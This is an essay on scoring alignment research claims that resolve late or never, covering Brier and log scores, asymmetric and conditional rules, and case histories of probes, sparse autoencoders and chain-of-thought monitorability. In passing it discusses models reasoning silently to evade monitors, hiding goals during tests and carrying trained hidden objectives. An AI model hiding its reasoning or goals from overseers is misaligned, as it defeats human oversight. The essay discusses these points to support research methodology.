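# Scoring alignment research claims that resolve late or never

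## Why so many alignment claims have no prompt answer

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who check them. One way to score claims comes from forecasting. The forecaster gives a claim a probability, someone later records whether it was true, and a formula turns the two into a score. Weather forecasts have been scored this way since about 1950. Scoring alignment claims this way requires an answer to score against, and for many of the most important claims the answer comes years late or never.

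Some alignment claims do resolve at once. If a researcher proves a theorem about a training method and writes the proof in a formal language, a program can check every step. People may still argue over whether the theorem describes any real system, but nobody needs to forecast whether the proof holds. A safety verdict, meaning a claim that a model, method or safeguard is safe or works well enough to rely on, is much harder to settle because it covers situations nobody has tested yet, often involving models that don't exist.

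*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper, calls tasks "crisp" when experts reliably agree on the right answer and "fuzzy" when reasonable experts may disagree. It argues that alignment has unusually many fuzzy tasks because researchers cannot put a possibly dangerous model where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers instead rely on indirect evidence from honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity and trials on weaker models, then judge how far the results apply to the situations they cannot test.

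Other sciences also depend on such judgements, and later experiments usually correct them. Physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment cannot rely on such correction, because people may deploy a misaligned model on the basis of an over-optimistic verdict before anyone finds the mistake. This argument is most convincing for the worst failures. Many smaller verdicts can turn out to be wrong without causing disaster, and those leave a record that somebody could score.

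### A probe and its three authors

In an invented case, three authors publish a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and flags false answers. It works on current models. The authors claim with 90% confidence that it will still detect false answers on new models three years later, though their actual confidence is 70%. Reviewers can rerun the tests on today's models but can't test models that don't exist yet, so the authors face no penalty for the extra 20 points when they publish. Two later papers then rely on the claim, and their conclusions hold only if the probe keeps working.

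This claim's only problem is that it resolves late, but others have worse problems. Resolving a claim means deciding, by a rule fixed beforehand, whether it has turned out true, false or void.

| How the claim resolves | An alignment example | The obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Late | The probe will still detect false answers on new models in three years | Time |
| Refutable, never confirmable | No later test will break this defence against jailbreaks | One break settles it; no number of survived tests does |
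| Conditional | If a developer trains its next model to reason silently, monitors will miss most sabotage | Void if the developer never does so |
| Counterfactual | Without last year's safety training, the model would have leaked private data | Nobody ran the other history |
| Never | A model whose weights no longer exist was hiding a goal during its tests | The evidence has gone |
| Nobody left to pay | No system built with this method will cause a global catastrophe | Failure removes the scorekeeper along with everyone else |

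The last row comes from *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of ways to reward honest answers that nobody can check. In Lehmann's plainer example, a manager asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. A bankrupt firm pays no bonuses, so the employee does best to answer zero whatever the real risk, and an expert asked about catastrophic risk has the same incentive.

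The jailbreak defence has the opposite problem. If forecasts are scored only when someone breaks the defence, the best policy is to predict failure every time. So whatever the evidence, forecasters have an incentive to predict that a claim will fail if nobody can confirm it, and that it will hold if nobody would survive its failure.

A conditional claim may also never resolve because the forecast itself can determine whether the condition is met. For example, a developer may drop a plan to use silent reasoning if forecasters predict that it will defeat the developer's monitors, and the claim is then void. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes the same problem in markets used to choose between actions by forecasting the results of each. If the organiser always takes the action with the best forecast, traders can sometimes gain by misreporting their beliefs.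 The known fix is to choose by lottery, giving every action some chance, and to scale up the payoffs to match. But an AI developer seems unlikely to accept a lottery that could make it release the model forecasters consider more dangerous.

For claims that are counterfactual or never resolve, the remaining option is to score people by comparing their answers with one another's. Lehmann advises against this when the truth will eventually be known, because scoring against the truth makes honest reporting the best strategy no matter what anyone else reports.

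### Scoring rules and honesty

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. The most common one goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a short paper from the US Weather Bureau. Brier's complaint was that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging": they worked out which forecast would score well instead of what the weather would do. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim turned out true and 0 if it turned out false. Lower is better. (Brier's own version added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2. The version now usual for yes-or-no questions runs from 0 to 1.)

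The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher is better, and 0 is perfect. With natural logarithms, the probe's three authors fare as follows:

| Stated confidence | Brier score if the probe works | Brier score if it fails | Expected Brier score, believing 70% | Expected log score, believing 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
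| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.61 |

By the authors' own lights, the honest number does better on both rules. This is no accident of the figures. Suppose an author believes a claim with probability p and states r. The Brier score will be (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The author cannot change the second term on the right. The first term is a square, so it reaches its minimum of zero only when r = p. The expected log score, p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), also has a single peak at r = p.

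*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the standard reference, defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating their real probability, and strictly proper if any other probability gives a worse expected score. Both rules here are strictly proper.

Propriety guarantees less than people sometimes assume. The exaggeration from 70% to 90% worsens the authors' expected Brier score by (0.2)² = 0.04. A better journal or a job offer could easily matter more to them than that, especially when the penalty is three years away. An exaggeration of 5 points worsens the expected score by only 0.0025, a sixteenth as much. And if the authors are right about their 70%, the probe works seven times in ten, and the overclaim then scores better than the honest number would have. One resolved claim is therefore weak evidence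 about anyone's honesty, though a long run of them is stronger evidence. The guarantee also assumes that people care only about their average score, not its spread.

The Brier and log scores differ most near certainty. An author who states 100% and turns out wrong gets a Brier score of 1 but a log score of minus infinity. According to a remark quoted in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), the log score's value judgement is that giving zero probability to something that was only very improbable is "an unforgivable sin". In practice people soften this penalty. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026), which scores AI agents on their stated chances of finishing a task, cuts off every probability at one in a million before taking the logarithm.

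### Punishing false reassurance

Neither rule distinguishes between directions of error. This matters in safety work because a probe that fails after its authors vouched for it can do more damage than one that works after its authors doubted it. The obvious remedy is to multiply the loss by some factor w whenever the bad outcome occurs.

This remedy breaks the rule. Let p now stand for the believed risk of the bad outcome and r for the reported risk. The expected loss becomes

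wp(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²,

and setting its slope to zero gives a best report of

r = wp/(wp + 1 − p).

With w = 4, a forecaster who believes the risk is 20% minimizes expected loss by reporting 50%, for a loss of 0.4 compared with 0.544 for an honest report. The probe's developers, who privately see a 30% risk of failure, would report 63%.

A reader who knows w can work backwards from a stated 50% to a believed 20% only if every forecaster exaggerates by exactly the formula. Some will report what they believe, out of honesty or because they never did the algebra, so a stated 50% could mean a believed risk of either 50% or 20%. The honest forecasters also score worse for reporting their true beliefs.

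The problem is general. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier result that multiplying a proper scoring rule by any weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. Looking at forecasts only after a disaster is the extreme case. The paper reports a simulation with 10,000 draws that compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" whose forecasts were always far too high. Over all cases, the extremist's average error was about four times as large, 2.51 against 0.64. When only the highest 5% of outcomes were counted, the extremist's was lower, 1.16 against 1.35.

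Their real-world example is the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the failure to warn the public, but the supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later. If a field reviewed its safety verdicts only after something had gone wrong, its members would learn to warn of danger whatever the evidence.

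### Asymmetric rules that stay proper

A scoring rule can penalize missed harm more heavily and still make honest reporting optimal. Building such a rule starts with the decisions people base on forecasts. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) gives the example of a city that cancels its fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%, its decision threshold. A developer might likewise stop relying on the probe once the stated risk of failure exceeds some threshold c.

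A cautious developer sets a low threshold c for withdrawing a probe, because it considers a missed failure far worse than a false alarm. The forecaster loses c points if the forecast triggers a needless withdrawal, and 1 − c points if it leaves a failing probe in use. If the true risk of failure is p, the expected penalty is c(1 − p) for withdrawing the probe and (1 − c)p for keeping it, so withdrawing has the lower expected penalty exactly when p is above c. An honest forecast therefore leads to the better decision whatever the value of c.

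Since honesty is best at every threshold, it is also best for any weighted sum over thresholds, provided that nobody changes the weights after seeing the outcome. Write v(c) for the weight at threshold c. A forecaster who reports risk r then loses

- the integral of (1 − c)v(c) from r to 1, if the harm occurs;
- the integral of c·v(c) from 0 to r, if it does not.

The slope of the expected loss is v(r)(r − p), which is negative when r is below p and positive when r is above it. So the minimum is at r = p, and it is the only one if v is positive everywhere between 0 and 1.

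Equal weights give half the Brier score. The log score corresponds to weights of 1/(c(1 − c)), which grow without limit near 0 and 1 (*Every pooling rule has its world*, 2026). Other weights can penalize the two kinds of error unequally. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) deals with medical risk models, where missing a cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy. One of the weightings it suggests is Beta(2,8), proportional to c(1 − c)⁷, which puts most of the weight on low thresholds. Under it, a forecaster who reported no risk of a harm that then occurred loses 1/90, and one who was certain of a harm that did not occur loses 1/360. The crude multiplier with w = 4 gives the same four-to-one ratio, but under this rule someone who believes the risk is 20% does best to report 20%.

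The drawback of this curve is that it gives forecasters little incentive to be exact about high risks. The incentive at any reported probability is proportional to the curve's weight there, and the weight at 70% risk is about a three-hundredth of its peak at 12.5%. The difference between 5% and 15% therefore affects the score a lot, while the difference between 70% and 90% affects it very little, which is probably appropriate for safety verdicts.

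The direction is easy to get wrong, though. Raghu and colleagues use a related curve, Beta(2,4), with r as the chance of success, and describe its family as a way to emphasize overconfident predictions. But by their formulas, total underconfidence gets a penalty of 1/30, twice the 1/60 for total overconfidence. For such a curve to penalize false reassurance more heavily, r has to be the probability of the harm.

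### More claims than anyone can check

All this matters more because alignment results now arrive too quickly for experts to weigh each one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents at a time read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on small open models and built on each other's results, for up to 48 hours per failure. Across all runs, they produced 1,601 methods. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

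Twenty-eight experienced researchers supplied ideas for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. This bias hardly affects the point about volume. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes another project, in which nine agents did 800 hours of research for about $18,000.

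The benchmarks settle part of the claim about such a method within an hour. Chen and colleagues also found that the best methods' gains held on tests that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they describe their benchmarks as only proxies for how a model behaves in use. So, as with the probe, we know that each successful method works in the settings tested, but not whether it will work in later ones.

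Bowkis and colleagues expect human review to get worse at catching errors in such work. Reviewers will have more to read in less time, and agents that learn from human approval will tend to make mistakes humans overlook. The agents may also share training data and assumptions, so many of their verdicts could be wrong at once.

One safeguard in the August study comes close to what scoring requires. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper on its method, which the system then froze so that nobody could revise it to fit the result. The paper covers the motivation, data and training settings, but it does not have to give a probability that the fix will last.

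## Writing a claim so that it can be scored later

Suppose an abstract contains the claim "Our probe robustly detects false answers and should generalise to future models." Nobody could grade that claim three years later. If the probe caught most false answers on one new model and hardly any on another, its defenders and critics could both quote the wording in their favour.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had the same problem when it reviewed the accuracy of forecasts of ten years or more. It found only a few studies that had graded large sets of such forecasts, commissioned another, and concluded that it was hard to learn much from any of them. Many of the forecasts were too vague to grade. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but nobody had defined how accurate a reliable forecast is. The 1972 forecast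 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check (it reached about 370).

Even precisely worded forecasts could be hard to score. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. The graders found two sources for the actual figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted from age 15. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and words such as "likely" can mean very different things to different people. As far as the reviewer could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them.

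### Six things to settle before publication

Suppose a paper comes out in January 2027. For somebody to be able to score its claim in 2030, the claim needs six parts, best written in this order because each depends on the ones before it.

| Step | What the probe's authors write |
|---|---|
| 1. Outcome and test | Refitted to a new model with our published code and data, the probe flags at least 80% of false answers and at most 1% of true ones on the question set deposited with the paper |
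| 2. Models and dates | The five most-downloaded open-weight models released in 2029, tested between January and June 2030 |
| 3. Probability | 90% that the probe passes on at least four of the five |
| 4. Fair trial | At least 500 false and 5,000 true answers from each model, collected by a team that includes none of us |
| 5. Who decides | A named researcher at another institution, with a named substitute |
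| 6. If nobody tests | We have set aside the money for the test; if it still proves impossible, the claim is void |

The first row mentions refitting because a probe reads the internal numbers of one model and cannot simply be moved to another, so the authors are vouching for a method for fitting a probe. The 1% limit is there because a probe could otherwise catch every false answer by flagging all answers. Authors can save themselves work by naming a test that somebody else maintains. OpenAI, for example, is releasing data and code from its tests of how well monitors can read models' reasoning. It has added results for several older models and promised them for future ones.

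The second row gives a rule for choosing models, so that neither the authors nor their critics can pick convenient ones later. The rule covers only models with public weights because outsiders cannot run a probe on a model whose internals they cannot see.

Specifying "four of the five" matters because the threshold can change the probability a lot. If the probe has a 95% chance of passing on each model and the results are independent, it has a 77% chance of passing on all five and a 98% chance of passing on at least four. Real models have a lot in common, which brings the two figures closer together, but "90% confident that it works on new models" could still refer to either threshold. It also helps to state a baseline, such as the share of earlier probes that still worked after three years, because forecasters can build an impressive record by making only easy forecasts, as Open Philanthropy's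 review points out.

Small tests make resolution partly a matter of luck. A probe that really catches 85% of false answers would fall short of the 80% mark about one time in six on a sample of 20, and almost never on a sample of 500. Enough false answers may be hard to come by, though. As OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes, models that misbehave less often in tests give a monitor less to detect. For the claim that no later test will break a jailbreak defence, the fair trial has to be an amount of attack, say 300 hours by people who get paid if they succeed. (A scoring rule can also use how long the defence survives.)

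The choice of judge depends on who can get access. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its safety claims. It splits the general assurance that monitoring works into six claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of the models and that they would detect an agent going rogue, so evaluators can find one claim false without rejecting the rest. When a claim can't be worded precisely, authors can name a person to judge it, although Open Philanthropy's review warns that this is often too expensive, and judges make mistakes.

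Authors are most likely to skip the last row, and leaving it blank can distort the probability in the third. Suppose the authors have no money for a test and believe there is a 70% chance that their probe still works. Other teams publish a test in 80% of cases where the probe has stopped working but only 20% of cases where it still works, because failures are more interesting. The chance of a published success is then 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the chance of a published failure is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If untested claims are void, the authors get the best expected Brier score by reporting 0.14/0.38, or 37%. If untested claims count as false, the best probability to report is 14%, and if they count as true, it is 76%. Paying for the test in advance would make it 70% again, which none of these defaults does.

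### How often well-made questions fail

Even carefully written questions can prove hard to score. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents draft 14,073 forecasting questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other agents rejected those that were ambiguous, weak or hard to resolve. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine. All were due to resolve by the end of 2025, within three months of being written.

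An expert then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found that 3 needed to be annulled. For one, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection, and for the other two, the sources named in the question did not publish the required figure. Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of 3.9% (range 1.1% to 8.4%), compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions.

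Disputes were more common than annulments. Three AI resolvers failed to give a unanimous answer on 131 of the 1,499 questions. Two of them were the same model with identical instructions, yet their answers differed 70 times. A different model settled the disputes, and when two of the three resolvers had given the same answer, its answer matched theirs only 74% of the time.

Some of the hardest questions required proof that something obscure had *not* happened. Everyone would know if the United States had attacked Greenland, but a web search that turns up no new names on a sanctions list doesn't show that officials added none. The claim "Nobody has broken this defence" has the same weakness, because perhaps nobody tried, or somebody succeeded and kept quiet. It is safer to tie resolution to something that leaves a record, such as a named evaluator's published result.

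Alignment claims will probably do worse than 4%, because they run for years instead of weeks and the most important ones can't be discarded for being awkward to resolve. By 2030 a website may have closed or a developer may have withdrawn a model. Authors can reduce these problems by naming a second source and by depositing the question set and code somewhere they don't control.

### What a date does to a claim

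Undated claims can go out of date quickly, and claims about models' written reasoning are an example. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can read those steps for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that current systems have to use this text as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks, and that people can understand it by default. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that the model had used it.

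Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model grade five reasoning models on whether a person could follow their reasoning and whether any necessary steps were missing. All five scored above 95% on both. The grades covered only hard problems that the models had solved correctly, and the study did not test models trying to hide anything. In December 2025, OpenAI called most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable" and found, based on two training runs, that reinforcement learning (training by reward) did not seem to reduce monitorability much at current scales.

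A year later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties behind monitorability were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". In one example from a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra worked without writing anything down and solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was solving problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

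None of this refutes the 2025 statements. Korbak and colleagues wrote about current systems and said that the property might not hold for future ones. Emmons and colleagues named their five models, and OpenAI warned that much larger training runs could change the result. Without those limits, the claim becomes "people can monitor AI systems by reading their reasoning", which two informed people could grade in opposite ways in December 2026.

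Carefully limiting a claim's scope can also make it less useful for planning. A statement about five named models of 2025 stays true, but it makes no prediction about the models of 2026, which is what a developer planning its safeguards needs. Suppose someone had claimed in December 2025, with 80% confidence, that no model AISI tested in the following year would solve 15-minute problems without written working. That claim would now be false, with a Brier score of 0.64, and we would have learned something about the claimant's judgement. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, did something similar for a real research agenda by setting up public prediction markets on its main assumptions, including whether leading systems would still be reasoning models.

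AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, is an outlook that draws on 25 expert interviews. An outlook like this can be scored once each expected change has a measure, a date and a probability, and "faster than we anticipated" can then be expressed as a number.

### Claims with a condition

The conditional claim about silent reasoning is that if a developer trains its next model to reason silently (event A), monitors will miss most sabotage (event B). The claim is void if A never happens. Later authors can use the same conditional form when their results depend on someone else's claim.

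Let a be the probability of A, p the forecaster's probability of B given A, and r the stated probability. A void claim adds nothing to the score, so the expected Brier score is

a[(r − p)² + p(1 − p)].

If the forecaster cannot affect a, then a is a constant multiplying the expected score, and the minimum is still at r = p. Voiding therefore keeps this and any other proper rule proper, but it weakens the incentive to report p. When A has a 10% chance, exaggerating by 20 points worsens the expected score by 0.004 instead of 0.04.

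Scoring can reward forecasters for voiding a claim if they can affect its condition, because a void claim incurs no loss, the same as a perfect forecast. A forecaster who works for the developer and isn't sure about B improves their expected score by getting the plan cancelled. An outsider can do the same with a pessimistic forecast. Suppose the developer goes ahead with probability 1 − r, where r is the forecast probability of B. A forecaster who believes 50% and reports it has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Reporting 100% gets the plan cancelled, which voids the claim and reduces the loss to zero.

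Giving a void claim a loss of 0.25, the same as always answering 50%, doesn't fix this. Confident experts then want the plan to go ahead, because they expect a loss below 0.25 if it does. With the same developer, someone who is 90% sure that the monitors will fail minimises their expected loss by saying 70%, so the rule now rewards understating the risk instead of overstating it. No other fixed loss works for everyone, because the neutral amount is p(1 − p), where p is the expert's actual belief, which the rule is supposed to bring out.

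*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies forecasts that change what they predict. In one example, officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%, and distancing prevents the cases. No single probability is correct, because any forecast above 50% prevents the cases and any forecast of 50% or less makes them certain. A pair of conditional forecasts can be correct if it predicts few cases with distancing and many without it.

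Splitting the forecast this way works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition and nothing else influences both the condition and the outcome. But Boeken and colleagues prove that even then, ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to elicit the correct forecasts, so a forecaster may gain by giving a different forecast.

### Why "B given A" is not the effect of A

An honest conditional forecast can also mislead its readers. In a hypothetical set of 100 new models, 50 are high-risk and 50 are low-risk. A safeguard halves the chance of a serious incident, and developers use it mostly on the high-risk models.

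| | With the safeguard | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Risky models | 45 models, 20% have an incident | 5 models, 40% |
| Tame models | 5 models, 2% | 45 models, 4% |
| All models | 50 models, 18.2% | 50 models, 7.6% |

A forecaster who knows all this and wants a good score should say 18% for a model with the safeguard and 8% for a model without it. Both numbers are right, but a policymaker who compared them would conclude that the safeguard more than doubles the risk and might ban it. A ban would raise the overall rate from 12.9% to 22%, while giving every model the safeguard would lower it to 11%.

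The forecasts are misleading as advice because the decision to adopt the safeguard is itself evidence about the model. Statisticians call this confounding, and the claim about silent reasoning has the same problem. Perhaps only careless developers would train a model that reasons silently, and their monitors would be poor anyway. The claim could then often come true even if silent reasoning had no effect.

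Sometimes better wording is enough. "Among models that the developer rated high-risk before choosing safeguards, those with this safeguard will have fewer incidents than those without it" compares the 20% with the 40%. But this wording only removes the differences that the rating captured. Developers often know things about their models that aren't in any published rating, and if that knowledge affects which safeguard they choose, some confounding remains.

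### Remedies and what they cost

The cleanest remedy is to choose at random which risky models get the safeguard. The two groups then differ on average only in the safeguard, so the gap between their incident rates estimates its effect. It would take about 80 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 20% at the usual significance level. Few developers have that many risky models, and half of them would go without a safeguard that seems to work. Developers could more easily randomise smaller things, such as which low-stakes tasks a new monitor covers, but the result would be weaker evidence about the dangerous cases.

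Decision markets, which use forecasts to choose between actions, can combine such a lottery with scaled-up payoffs. Under Wang and Pfeiffer's rule, an organiser who picks an action with probability φ divides the score for forecasts about that action by φ. Those forecasts are scored with probability φ and count 1/φ times as much, so φ cancels out of the expected score. Forecasters don't need to know φ, as long as they trust that every action has some chance of being picked.

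Forecasters have no reason to trust the lottery if the developer would overrule it whenever it picked the dangerous option. Dividing scores by the chance of selection also makes them swing widely. If silent reasoning has a 2% chance of selection, the multiplier is 50, and a Brier loss of 0.25 becomes 12.5. In Wang and Pfeiffer's version, traders buy securities in advance that pay out 1/φ, where φ is the chance of selection. Nobody can lose more than they have already paid, but the stakes remain high.

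Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions that don't need a lottery. In the first, the forecaster gets a share of whatever the decision-maker gains from the outcome, plus a proper score scaled so that the forecaster does best by reporting exactly what they believe. This requires a number for how good each outcome is, and that number would come from the developer. If the developer cares less about a sabotaged model than the public does, the forecaster's score will also give it less weight than the public would.

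The other solution is to score an unbiased estimate of the squared gap between the forecast, r, and the true chance of the outcome under that forecast, p. The expected Brier score also includes p(1 − p), the unavoidable loss from the event being uncertain, which makes a void claim attractive. Two independent trials can remove this term. If their results are y₁ and y₂, each 1 or 0, the forecaster's penalty is (r − y₁)(r − y₂). Its expected value is (r − p)², so an honest forecaster expects no penalty whether or not the condition occurs. A forecaster who can make the condition impossible also gets no penalty, so honesty is the single best policy only if every condition keeps some chance of happening.

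This approach requires a second trial. For silent reasoning, that would mean training another model the same way, independently enough that one failure doesn't make the other more likely. A developer could do this with small models but hardly with its largest one, and a one-off event can't be run again.

When no remedy is practical, the claim can still be worth scoring as a plain prediction. The accurate wording is "among developers who train models this way, monitors will miss most sabotage", which doesn't imply that a careful developer would get the same result.

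### When an early result can stand in for a late one

Authors who make a ten-year claim get no feedback on it for much of a career. Scoring the claim on an earlier result gives them feedback sooner, but it can reward them for misreporting what they believe. Suppose the probe's authors think there is a 40% chance that it will still work in ten years and an 80% chance that it will pass a test next year. If next year's result replaces the ten-year one, they should expect to score best by reporting 80% for the ten-year claim, twice their actual estimate.

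The early result first has to be converted into a probability of the later one. Suppose 48% of probes that pass after one year work at ten years, and 8% of probes that fail do. A scorer can fix those two numbers beforehand, then penalize the authors by the squared gap between their reported probability and whichever number applies. If they give their probe an 80% chance of passing at one year, their best report is 0.8 × 48% + 0.2 × 8% = 40%, which is also their honest probability that it will work at ten years. Any error in the conversion carries over into the reports, however. If the scorer had used 70% instead of 48%, the best report would be 58%.

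An early result can substitute for a late one to the extent that we know how closely the two have correlated in the past. Alignment research has almost no cases where researchers could compare an early result with a ten-year result. It has more cases where they could compare one-year and three-year results, so a scorer could start with those.

A failed test is often more informative than a passed one. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for the monitoring of written reasoning to work, and proposes an indicator for each. Because all five are required, one clear failure is enough to show a problem, while five passes show only that none has failed yet. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) similarly describes its own test as a "canary" for models getting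 better at shaping or hiding their reasoning.

An indicator near its ceiling is also hard to interpret. The five models that Emmons and colleagues tested scored too close together to show which was nearest to the point where monitoring fails, although a fall from 99% to 70% would give the early warning they expect from their measure. A measure without a ceiling, such as the length of the longest problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, can change noticeably well before monitoring fails.

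Early results can also stop predicting late ones. Korbak and colleagues describe new designs that might let models reason without words, and a record from models that write out their reasoning would be of little use in predicting results for those designs. The scorer should therefore write down what would cancel the conversion, such as most leading models no longer reasoning in text. Authors will also learn to make probes that pass the one-year test, whether or not the probes last. The early score should be provisional, and the ten-year claim should stay open so that its actual result can replace that score.

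## Scoring a claim when the evidence finally arrives

In December 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, which tried to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model represents a statement as true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs no labelled examples. It turns each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no, and trains a probe to give them probabilities that add up to about 1, with one high and the other low. The probabilities should fit this pattern because a statement and its negation can't both be true. Across six models and ten datasets, the probe's answers were on average 4% more accurate than the models' own. They stayed accurate even when the prompt pushed a model towards wrong answers.

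Within seven months, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that probes of this kind failed to generalise in very basic ways, such as from statements to their negations. In December 2023, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, which proved that the structure isn't unique to truth. However you sort the questions into two groups, some probe meets the CCS test perfectly while reporting only which group a question is in. In experiments, when the researchers added an irrelevant random word to each prompt, the trained probe often reported the word instead of the answer. When a character in the prompt gave an opinion, the probe could report that opinion instead.

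Sparse autoencoders have a longer and less settled history. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few "features" from a long dictionary, in the hope that each feature matches one concept. In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* split the 512 neurons of a very small model into more than 4,000 features, which people found much easier to interpret than the neurons. By May 2024 the company had extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Some related to deception and other dangerous behaviour, though Anthropic warned readers not to conclude much from their mere existence.

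Google DeepMind's interpretability team then tested the features on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025) that probes built on the features did worse than an ordinary linear probe, especially on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. As a result, the team deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders. A month earlier, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had found that sparse autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage over simple methods across more than 100 datasets.

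Peng, Movva and colleagues replied in June 2025 that such tests target concepts the researcher already has in mind, while sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. An Anthropic exercise from March 2025 gives this some support. Three of four teams found a hidden objective that the company had trained into a model, with sparse autoencoders among their tools. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the features themselves. On artificial data, the autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features while explaining 71% of the variance. On real models, versions with partly random features did almost as well on several standard tests.

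### What exactly turned out false

A scorer who reads these histories in 2026 has to separate several statements that people tend to remember as one.

| Statement | Made | Later evidence | Delay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS was more accurate than the models' own answers on ten datasets | December 2022 | Nobody has overturned the measurement | – | Stands |
| Passing the CCS consistency test shows that a probe has found what the model knows | December 2022 | Farquhar and colleagues | 12 months | False when made |
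| Sparse autoencoder features will make better detectors than simple probes | 2023–24, mostly by readers | Smith and colleagues | 10 to 17 months | Overstated by readers |
| Leading models need written reasoning for sufficiently hard problems | July 2025 | AISI's findings of December 2026 | 17 months | True then, weakening since |

The proof about CCS applies to the models of 2022 as much as to later ones, so the second statement was already false when it appeared. Anyone who had given it 90% should get the full penalty of 0.81. It is less clear whether Burns and colleagues ever made that statement. Their title refers to discovering knowledge, but they called their results an initial step, and the measurements they reported are still valid. Without a sentence written for scoring, a judge has to decide which statement the authors were asserting, and that decision affects the score more than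 the later evidence does.

An outdated statement should count against its authors only if its wording covered the later period. When readers claim more than a result shows, the penalty should go to whichever reader put a probability on the exaggerated claim. Almost nobody did, so the most widely shared mistake about sparse autoencoders doesn't count against anyone's score.

### Evidence that comes in degrees

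Much of this evidence leaves informed people somewhere between "true" and "false". A judge can record that as a probability. Write q for the judge's probability, given years later, that the claim was true, and S(r, true) and S(r, false) for the scores that a stated probability r earns under an ordinary proper scoring rule. The graded score is

q·S(r, true) + (1 − q)·S(r, false).

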